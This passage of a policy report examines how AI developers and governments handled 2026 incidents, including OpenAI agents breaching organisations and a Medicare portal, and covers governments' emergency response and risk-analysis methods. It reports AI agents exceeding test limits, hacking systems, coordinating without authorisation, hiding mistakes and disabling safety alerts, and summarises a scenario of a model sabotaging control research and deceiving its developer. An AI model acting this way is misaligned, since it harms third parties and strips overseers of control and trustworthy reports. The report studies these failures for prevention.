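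Failures of routine and information best explain OpenAI's decisions between May and July. This explanation fits OpenAI's admission that its response leaders were uninformed, the advice of the on-call staff, and the speed with which the company acted after 20 July. However, OpenAI may have found it less embarrassing to call its leaders uninformed than reckless. The quick response is also ambiguous evidence, because by then another company had suffered a breach and OpenAI could no longer realistically stay silent.

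The two explanations can also both be true. Executives may have taken a risk by testing quickly with little monitoring, leaving staff to judge confusing signs using routines designed for ordinary security problems. In that case, a better escalation rule might have prevented this attack, but executives would still have had reasons to leave other dangers unmonitored.

Several unpublished facts would help to settle whether the failure was a gamble or a fault in routine. If the team in May told a senior executive what it saw, the case that it was a gamble becomes much stronger. If the team told nobody because no rule required it to, the routine was at fault. The dates and full text of the emails would show what the executives knew when they replied. Records from 27 June and 7 July would show whether anyone with authority considered stopping the tests or delaying their restart, and what part deadlines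 played. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning, which is the evidence most needed.

### Intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other AI developers have disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). DT Next reports that Google and Meta have also revealed attacks by models that escaped their testing environments, and that none of the three companies knew about the attacks at the time.

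These cases partly support the idea that many organisations would have missed the signs at OpenAI. They may also mean that the companies share a weakness. All of them compete on speed and run hacking tests with safeguards turned off, and they had little experience of agents this capable. If several developers bought their test environments from the same contractor, one mistake by that contractor could expose all of them, as in the common-cause failures of older industries.

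OpenAI seems to have had more incidents than its competitors, and more serious ones. DT Next counts about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations, or misbehaved in other ways, such as hiding mistakes. The Indian Express describes the cases at Anthropic and Meta as smaller in scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, told the *Times* that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI because it had very bad security and sloppy training, although he thought its competitors were not much better.

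Counts of disclosed incidents are a poor guide to how safe each company is. A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. For example, OpenAI's September disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, came with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. A fairer comparison would account for how many tests each company ran, how it monitored them, and how long its staff took to respond to the first sign of trouble, but outsiders have a timeline of the staff response only for OpenAI.

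### Changes to incident response

In its August report, OpenAI promised to add a procedure for misaligned models to its existing plan for safety incidents. Most of the changes it promised correspond to a gap in how it handled the events of May to July.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| Staff saw the message board, but response leaders did not learn about it | Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents |
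| On-call staff advised that a test could continue | A clear decision on who can pause or end an activity |
| Responders repaired the server without dealing with the model | Safety and security specialists on the same response |
| Tests resumed after two days | A clear decision on who can approve a restart |
| Agents kept working for hours after the alarm on 19 July | Tools that can quickly stop every test of a given kind |

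OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to research, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts go to people on duty day and night. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

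The rule about pausing is probably the most important change, because it moves the burden of proof. On 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required them to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false. Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's managers had done the reverse by expecting engineers to prove that it was unsafe to launch.

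The rule will be hard to keep if it produces many false alarms. Suppose the system sends 20 severe alerts a day, and staff cannot rule out a problem within half an hour for one in ten of them. OpenAI would then have to pause something twice a day. Managers with a launch date might ask for less sensitive alerts, or staff might call alerts false more readily. Each change could look reasonable, as NASA's decisions about the O-rings did. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing how often staff pause work and how often they judge a severe alert false.

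In September, the new system faced its first known test on an event that its designers had not studied beforehand, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later. This was much faster than in the spring, when OpenAI's response leaders were still unaware of the message board weeks after a team had seen it. But the new safeguards had failed to keep the model off the internet, and DT Next reports that a later review found other unauthorised access that OpenAI had not detected. The company then paused training of its most advanced models.

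Since October, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) has reported that agents doing two internal coding tasks weakened and turned off alerts meant to catch misbehaving models. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, and promised further reviews and stricter safety requirements. Until OpenAI can prevent this, its 30-minute rule will depend on alerts that the agents may be able to disable.

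On 22 October METR and Redwood published a summary of a separate review that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring up to 21 July. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security in August, according to one of Reuters' sources. Such an expensive step is better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise would be. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes layers of protection that begin with sandboxes during research and continue through close monitoring when the company's own staff use a model. These protections cover the stage at which the July attack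 began, well before any release.

The new procedures still depend on people using them under pressure. OpenAI could test this by staging an unannounced drill in the week before a launch. Staff would see a realistic but ambiguous sign of agents working together, and OpenAI would record how long the warning took to reach someone who could stop the work. If an external evaluator designed the drill and published the result, outsiders would not have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well its staff respond.

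## Failures inside governments during an AI emergency

OpenAI could stop its own tests once its leaders understood what was happening. If dangerous agents are already running on other people's computers, or a developer refuses to stop them, a government may have to act. A government has more power than a company, but its information and authority are divided among more organisations, many of which have never dealt with an AI developer.

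### Six steps from notice to action

If AI agents escaped from a developer and began disrupting hospital computers, officials would have to complete roughly six steps before the government could help, although some could overlap.

| Step | What officials have to settle | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether something has happened | The developer reports late, or to the wrong office |
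| Interpretation | What it is and how far it could spread | Only the developer has the facts, or an agency holds them in classified files it cannot share |
| Assignment | Which agency leads | Jurisdictions overlap, so agencies compete or each waits for another |
| Legal authority | What the law lets that agency do | Lawmakers wrote the powers for other kinds of emergency |
| Decision | Whether to act on incomplete evidence | Leaders wait for certainty, or follow a plan written for the previous crisis |
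| Execution | Whether people carry out the order | The order does not arrive, or staff lack the skills and equipment |

Governments have long had to depend on companies for facts in emergencies. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil well blew out in 2010, the US Coast Guard put the leak at 1,000 barrels a day, a figure that apparently came from BP. Government scientists later estimated about 60,000. In 2012, BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the leak. A government would have similar trouble counting escaped AI agents without the developer's records.

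Courts can also overturn an emergency order after leaders have acted on it. In April 1952 President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do so. A president who ordered a developer to shut down a data centre might face the same challenge, and the developer's lawyers could be asking a judge to suspend the order within hours of receiving it.

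### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave parliament in November, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the portal, which a department called Services Australia runs. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal program files and settings,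 and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
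| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the break-in | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the incident while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. It gave notice four weeks later and said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. The company had written to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and staff saw it on Friday afternoon.

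OpenAI and Services Australia both treated the incident as an ordinary vulnerability report. OpenAI described its discovery as a "security vulnerability" in a message to a public mailbox, and Services Australia's staff spent several days checking that the vulnerability was real. This routine suits ordinary reports, because the person reporting a flaw has usually found it without doing any harm, and the agency's technicians can repair it without telling the prime minister. But OpenAI was reporting that its own AI system had already exploited the flaw, which raised the separate question of what else OpenAI's agents had done.

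The 36-hour delay did little damage in this case. If an agent were copying itself and doubling the number of computers it controlled every 12 hours, the same delay would allow three doublings, so 100 infected computers would become 800. The nine days before the prime minister's office found out would allow 18 doublings, more than enough to reach every vulnerable computer in a country.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the break-in should not have happened and that the company's response was "not enough". Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI now watched models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounded if they used the internet unexpectedly. He said this had let the company tell the New South Wales government about another case of improper access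 within 48 hours. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at Anthropic, testified that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary. The faster notice to New South Wales shows that OpenAI had improved its procedure, but without such a law, a less cooperative developer could still have said nothing.

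### What Australia's own agencies missed

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Services Australia also had 83 days to notice the intrusion on its own, and no published record shows that it did. Albanese said in September that investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the agent.

Services Australia had some warning that its defences needed work. In June 2024 the national audit office, ANAO, found that the agency's arrangements for investigating and recovering from cyber incidents were only partly effective. The agency agreed to ten recommendations. Before the break-in, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* advised all government bodies that advanced AI would make old computer systems a more dangerous weakness. The Medicare portal was such a system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web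 portal*. The minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site only after the AI agent had got in.

These documents describe the agency's general condition, so they do not prove that better procedures would have caught this intrusion. An agent that reads a few files on a public-facing server leaves less evidence than a thief who copies millions of records. Still, the audit and the advice had identified this kind of weakness, and the old portal stayed online.

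Officials may also have reached conclusions too early. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other agencies, including the New South Wales crime statistics office, appeared "entirely normal". The state's premier, Chris Minns, separately said that an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at that office. It is unclear from published accounts whether the two men meant the same contact.

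The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but it has not released the findings. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, while Marles said the review showed that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world. Outsiders cannot check Marles's claim without the findings. Services Australia was also partly judging its own mistakes, since it was one of the bodies that carried out the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an account on an unsigned blog that links to the official documents.

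Ministers said in September that a taskforce would consider whether anybody had broken the law. In November the federal police said they had not begun an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. No agency had formally asked the police to consider prosecuting OpenAI, so none had to decide against it.

Australia plans a regulator that could fine developers for failing to report quickly. The review also recommends exploring legal protection for developers that disclose accidents and near misses, and exploring criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. These two recommendations may conflict, because the threat of prosecution could discourage disclosure, as California's lawsuit may at OpenAI. The protection would therefore need to cover early reports clearly enough for an engineer to rely on it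 outside working hours.

### Scattered intelligence before 11 September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several parts of the American government held the important facts, rather than one company as in the Medicare case. The 9/11 Commission, an independent inquiry that Congress set up, published its report in 2004.

In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia. It learned that he had an American visa but did not place him on the watchlist that would have alerted border officials. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The two men went on the watchlist only in late August 2001, when both were already in the United States.

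The FBI then began to look for Mihdhar. A criminal investigator in New York wanted to help, but an FBI analyst told him that the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases did not allow it. The Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules. The FBI gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and labelled it "routine", which gave him 30 days. Mihdhar and Hazmi helped to hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

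That summer an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. Officials did not connect these cases with each other or with the search for Mihdhar.

The Commission wanted agencies to replace "need to know" with a duty to share. The analyst's case suggests that changing the written rule is not enough. Staff who expect to be punished for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little, will treat an unclear rule as a ban on sharing.

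The inquiry also described failures in the later steps. Hijacking procedures assumed that the pilots would not try to hide the aircraft, that officials would have time to consult up the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not want to die. Fighter jets from Virginia flew east over the Atlantic instead of north towards Washington, partly because their standard departure route led that way. Their lead pilot was thinking of a Russian attack from the sea. Vice-President Cheney later authorised pilots to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The last hijacked aircraft had crashed by the time the order reached regional commanders, who did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York.

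In an AI emergency, the important facts could be spread across several agencies. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign government has stolen a model, government testers might know that the model can hack into power stations, and a police force might have a record of an unexplained payment for computing power. Each fact would be far more alarming to someone who knew the other two. The intelligence agency would find it hard to share what it knows, because revealing how it learned of the theft could endanger its source.

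The analogy is weaker in two respects. Private companies hold most of the crucial facts about their AI models, so a government would lack information even if its agencies shared everything they had. The Commission also knew, in hindsight, which clues had mattered. The judge Richard Posner argued in a 2004 review of its report that surprise attacks are very hard to prevent, and that reorganising intelligence around one failure could make other failures more likely. A duty to share AI test results would also require staff to sort them, as would a channel that bypasses managers inside a company.

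### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Britain had a pandemic plan before Covid-19, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

When Covid-19 arrived, the UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Planners assumed that a new flu would spread whatever the government did, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing large numbers of deaths. They gave much less thought to stopping transmission through mass testing, contact tracing or border controls. The government's 2017 public risk register estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that an outbreak of another new disease might kill up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Ministers had to abandon the strategy almost as soon as the pandemic began.

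In February 2016, British officials rehearsed for an outbreak of MERS, which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. A much larger flu exercise followed that October, with more than 900 participants. By June 2020, the government had finished acting on fewer than half of the 22 lessons from the flu exercise. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work.

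Hallett also criticised the number of committees and agencies involved, and the rule that a single "lead department" prepares for each risk. A health department can plan for hospitals, but it has little power over schools, borders or the economy. She recommended that the Cabinet Office, which works for the prime minister, lead on emergencies that affect the whole country.

Governments could easily make a similar mistake in an AI emergency because the most readily available plan is the one for a cyberattack. That plan is designed for a human attacker with a purpose, and it depends on defenders repairing systems faster than the attacker can find new weaknesses. It would suit a criminal using AI, but it offers little guidance for handling a model whose developer has lost control of it, or one that staff must preserve as evidence while preventing it from running.

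The comparison with pandemics has limits. Officials can telephone an AI model's developer, whereas a virus has no owner, and a model needs computers and electricity to run. Pandemics also recur often enough for planners to learn from earlier ones, but no country has yet had an AI catastrophe. South Korea improved its testing and contact tracing after its 2015 MERS outbreak, which helped it respond to COVID-19 in 2020, so a plan based on the previous crisis can work well if the next one resembles it.

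Plans may also matter less than Hallett's first report implies. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States and Britain first and second for preparedness, and both did badly in the pandemic. The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, also blamed decisions. Drawing on modelling, it said that locking down one week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. A better plan might have made an earlier decision easier, but ministers would still have had to make it while few people were visibly ill.

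### Who would act in late 2026

**United States.** A 2016 presidential directive divided the response to a major cyberattack among the FBI, which investigates, the Department of Homeland Security, which helps victims, and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates intelligence. On 4 October 2026, President Trump added the Super Intelligence Force. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists its four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

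The force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It is also reviewing how agencies learn about AI breaches, so it is still designing the reporting process it would depend on in an emergency. None of its four leaders comes from the FBI or Homeland Security, although both would be needed on the first day of an emergency. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies, so developers have a reason to be careful about what they tell the force.

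Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he is considering making it mandatory and that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The first legally required notice might therefore go to California officials, and the federal government would depend on them to pass it on.

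**European Union.** Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice gives deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns of the model's involvement:

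- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. This is the clearest legal authority in any of the three jurisdictions. But developers' duties apply to models on the European market, and it is doubtful whether they cover a research model that a developer uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. National governments remain responsible for police, hospitals and power grids. Under a separate law, a hospital that suffers a major cyberattack must warn its national authorities within 24 hours. Those authorities could be responding to the damage for days before the AI Office receives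 the developer's explanation of the cause.

In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre would handle a cyberattack, while the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models mostly by agreement with developers, could explain what a model might do next. Ministers would meet in COBR, the government's emergency committee. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary emergency regulations, even to requisition property, but no government has used that power, and it would not extend to data centres abroad.

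Britain had a partial test in November 2026, when a cyberattack locked people out of online benefit and pension services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack, and he ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences, as summarised in ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026). He had authority over the department under attack, but would have had much less over a foreign developer whose model was responsible.

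### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The bureaucratic politics model predicts that agencies will work against one another when their interests differ. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is limited evidence for this.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March.

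This was mainly a conflict between the government and a company. Civilian agencies said they would follow the president's order, and there is little public evidence that they resisted it. The best sign of a split within the government is an Axios report in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's new Mythos model while the government was defending the ban in court. The agency works on hacking and defence against it, so it had a strong reason to want the model. But a united government might also punish a supplier in public while continuing to use a product it needed, and nobody has published the internal exchanges that would show whether Hegseth's office objected.

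The dispute matters in an emergency because officials may need a developer's staff to explain what its model is doing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who led the negotiations with Anthropic, is now one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. He knows the company well, but its executives may hesitate to give him information that could help the government in a later dispute.

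### Exercises with officials

The research organisation RAND has run crisis games called *The Day After* since the 1990s, when it used them to study nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Players deal with an imagined crisis, then return to the present and discuss which preparations would have helped. In the Day After AGI series, players act as the American president's senior national security advisers and must agree on what to recommend.

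In a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency, AI agents carry out damaging cyberattacks in the United States, but the players do not know at first who or what is responsible. RAND found that the players' preferred response depended heavily on the attacker's identity. They considered retaliation and deterrence if a foreign state was responsible, but if the agents were acting alone, they needed technical help and perhaps the cooperation of that same state. RAND recommended better tools for analysing such attacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and communication channels arranged in advance.

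The game shows why interpretation comes before assignment and decision. Retaliating against a country that was not responsible could start a second crisis. The game is weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because the players were stand-ins for real officials, they had no careers or budgets at stake, and RAND chose a scenario in which the culprit was hard to identify.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also held two exercises on AI incidents in 2024 with federal agencies, AI developers and other firms. They led to a guide, published in January 2025, on what information companies should voluntarily share and with whom. The exercises probably did more to acquaint real officials with their counterparts than a game with stand-ins could. However, they dealt largely with attacks on AI systems rather than with a developer losing control of its own agents.

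An exercise can reveal faults that nobody then fixes. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, a flu pandemic exercise with 19 federal agencies and 12 states. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and what the health department had authority to do. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, and in March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the federal disaster agency. An AI exercise would be more useful if one named official had to report six months later on which faults remained.

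### The case that states respond better than expected

Some writers think AI researchers underestimate governments because they judge them by how they act in quiet times. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of the most advanced AI once officials grasp the stakes. He compares this with early 2020, when the country went from apparent indifference to lockdowns and trillions of dollars in emergency spending within a few weeks. He also expects the government to act late and clumsily.

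The official inquiries themselves contain evidence for this view. On the morning of 11 September 2001, aviation officials ordered every aircraft over the United States to land for the first time, and controllers brought down about 4,500 without an accident. In 2020 the British tax authority took about a month to build a scheme to pay the wages of millions of idle workers, and the American government helped companies to develop, test and begin distributing Covid-19 vaccines within a year.

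States can act very quickly when an emergency order calls for more of something their staff already do, but they act much more slowly when they have to invent the procedure. In the successes above, controllers already landed aircraft every day, the tax authority already had employers' payroll records, and drug companies already knew how to run trials. Britain struggled much more with national contact tracing, for which it had to recruit and train thousands of people during the outbreak.

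A fast response may not make up for a late start. Governments had weeks to change course in early 2020, and had repeated chances to correct mistakes as the pandemic continued. If a stolen model reaches servers in many countries before officials have interpreted the first report, even an excellent response may only limit the damage.

Officials could prepare for an AI emergency by basing their response on existing procedures. Cloud computing companies, for instance, already suspend customers who do not pay or who distribute malware. An emergency order to cut off a group of AI agents could use the same procedure if officials know whom to call at each company, can describe the agents precisely, and have the legal power to compel compliance.

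## How organisational failure enters catastrophe scenarios and risk estimates

Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe requires an assumption about how companies and governments will respond to danger. OpenAI's staff noticed several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but the tests continued, so the simplest assumption, that organisations will act as soon as they detect danger, is not always right. Analysts use four main methods to work out how a catastrophe might happen, and each represents a different part of what happens inside an organisation.

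| Method | What it represents | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative scenario | Particular people making decisions in a particular order | How likely the story is |
| Hazard analysis | Who gives orders to whom, and what information comes back | Probabilities and informal influence |
| Fault tree or probabilistic risk assessment | Combinations of events that lead to disaster | Decisions inside an organisation, unless the analyst adds them |
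| Simulation game | Rivals who react to one another | Lost messages and slow procedures within each rival |

### Scenarios that turn on one decision

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate organisational risk with a short story about an AI company that hired its chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the next model could make hacking into critical systems much easier, and that the company's safeguards are too weak for such a model. The other executives reply that competitors do much less, and that research will have improved the safeguards by launch. The officer is outnumbered and signs off on the plan.

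A few months after the launch, an inexperienced hacker uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that kind of help but makes no fundamental changes. When the officer asks to delay an even larger model, the chief executive replies that last time "it turned out to be fine". The officer resigns, and a non-disparagement agreement keeps the reason from the public. A more agreeable successor quickly approves the new model, which terrorists use to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

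The outcome depends on the officer's signature. By resigning, the officer leaves the decision to somebody more willing to sign. Staying and refusing would at least have forced the other executives to overrule or dismiss the officer openly, although it is unclear in the story whether a refusal would have been binding. If the story treated the company as a single actor, there would be no such step, because the company would hold only one opinion of its safeguards.

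In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues tell a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its safety team finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the company's most capable model, Agent-4, has been sabotaging research into how to control it. For example, Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to its processing, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. The team asks the company to stop using the model. A whistleblower leaks a memo from the team to the press, and the White House responds by setting up an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials.

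The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes narrowly to continue with quick fixes, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers, who prove that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company.

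Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues begin both endings with the same committee and the same evidence. This shows how much could depend on the committee's vote, but they do not explain what would decide it. An analyst using the bureaucratic politics model would ask who chose the members, what each would lose from a delay, and whether the safety team could speak to them directly.

*AI 2027* also shows why a committee's speed matters. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. If the committee takes two weeks to decide, each copy has the equivalent of nearly two years to prepare for the result.

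Raymond Arnold's essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* examines a plan, favoured by some AI researchers, in which a developer uses weak models to learn how to control slightly stronger ones, and then repeats the process. Arnold points out that the plan assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that somebody with authority will ask before each increase in capability whether the next model is safe to run, and that the company will be willing to stop indefinitely if it is not.

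Arnold doubts that a company would stop, for reasons based largely on his own experience as a manager. A pause leaves people waiting for instructions, and finding work for them takes time that managers need for thinking about the danger. Employees who do not know what will happen to them during a pause may fear for their jobs, so managers put off discussing a pause. People are also slow to notice a danger if noticing it would mean giving up a major plan.

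A developer also faces this decision repeatedly. If it has a 90% chance of deciding correctly before each of five models, the chance that it gets all five right is 59% (0.9⁵).

Arnold doubts that a company could acquire the necessary habits quickly. Genesis Health System, an American hospital group, reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of changes to its management and culture. Arnold is not sure what the group measured or whether to believe such claims. Even so, the comparison is worrying, because hospitals usually find out that they have harmed someone much sooner than AI developers do.

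These scenarios can identify paths that an abstract model would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues published their story a year before Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. But adding details makes a story less likely, even as it becomes more convincing. If a scenario needs six events, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 12% chance of happening. A reader who finds every step plausible may estimate a much higher probability.

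### Hazard analysis of a release decision

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a more systematic way to search for such paths. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it in aviation, railways and the car industry. Engineers using older methods often look for parts that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, but someone makes an unsafe decision because they lack information or assume something false.

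An analysis has four stages:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which conditions, called hazards, could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives orders and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each order could be unsafe.
4. Work out why somebody might give an unsafe order, or why a safe one might not be carried out.

Suppose a developer's safety team tests new models and a release committee decides when to launch them. The committee is a *controller* that gives orders to the product team and gets *feedback* from the safety team's reports. Its *process model*, or picture of the situation it is trying to control, is what its members believe about the AI model and its safeguards.

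One of the committee's orders is to delay a launch. STPA asks how this order could contribute to harm in four ways.

| Problem with the order | Example |
|---|---|
| The committee does not give it | A model can help novices make a biological weapon, and the launch goes ahead |
| The committee gives it when it is harmful | The delayed update would have fixed a flaw that criminals are already using |
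| The timing is wrong | The order comes after business customers have received the model |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The committee lifts the delay when engineers announce a fix, before anyone has tested it |

The analyst then looks for causes. Suppose the committee allows a dangerous launch. The safety team may have tested the model on Monday and accurately reported that it passed. The research team may then have trained it further on Tuesday, as it often does in the week before a launch. The report form has no space for the model's version number, so the committee approved an untested version on Wednesday. Each group followed its procedure, but the committee's process model was wrong and the committee received no feedback that would correct it.

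Orders can also be misunderstood. The committee might vote for a delay, which the product team takes to cover only the public app. Unless somebody reports back on what the team has switched off, the committee will believe it has stopped the launch. Both problems are fairly easy to fix. The committee could refuse to vote until the version numbers match, and the product team could confirm every place where the model is still available. An analyst who treats the company as a single actor would be unlikely to propose either rule, because they would assume that the company knows which model it has tested and where that model is running.

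*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that helps with research at an AI developer. The agent can read valuable code and use the internet, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Weaker AI models and human auditors check its work. The setup comes from a 2025 sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

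For the demonstration, Mylius concentrated on the danger that the agent sends secret code to outsiders. A group of developers called the blue team can shut the agent down. In one scenario, the blue team catches the agent trying to steal code but delays the shutdown because the agent is doing high-priority research. Mylius lists four possible causes:

- the company's research goals conflict with its security rules;
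- the blue team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough;
- security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist;
- decision-makers underestimate the damage from a theft compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent then steals the code, and the company has set a precedent for overriding its shutdown rule. A year after Mylius described this scenario, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. The two cases are only partly alike, because nobody has shown that research leaders pressured those staff.

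Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that less structured methods might miss. When he wrote, developers' frontier safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. His evidence is limited because he studied a hypothetical system and compared his results with a safety case sketch that was never meant to be exhaustive. A better test would be to have two teams analyse the same real system, one using STPA and the other using ordinary discussion, and compare what they find.

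Mylius cites evidence from a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of the company's services. Google thought that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused trouble.

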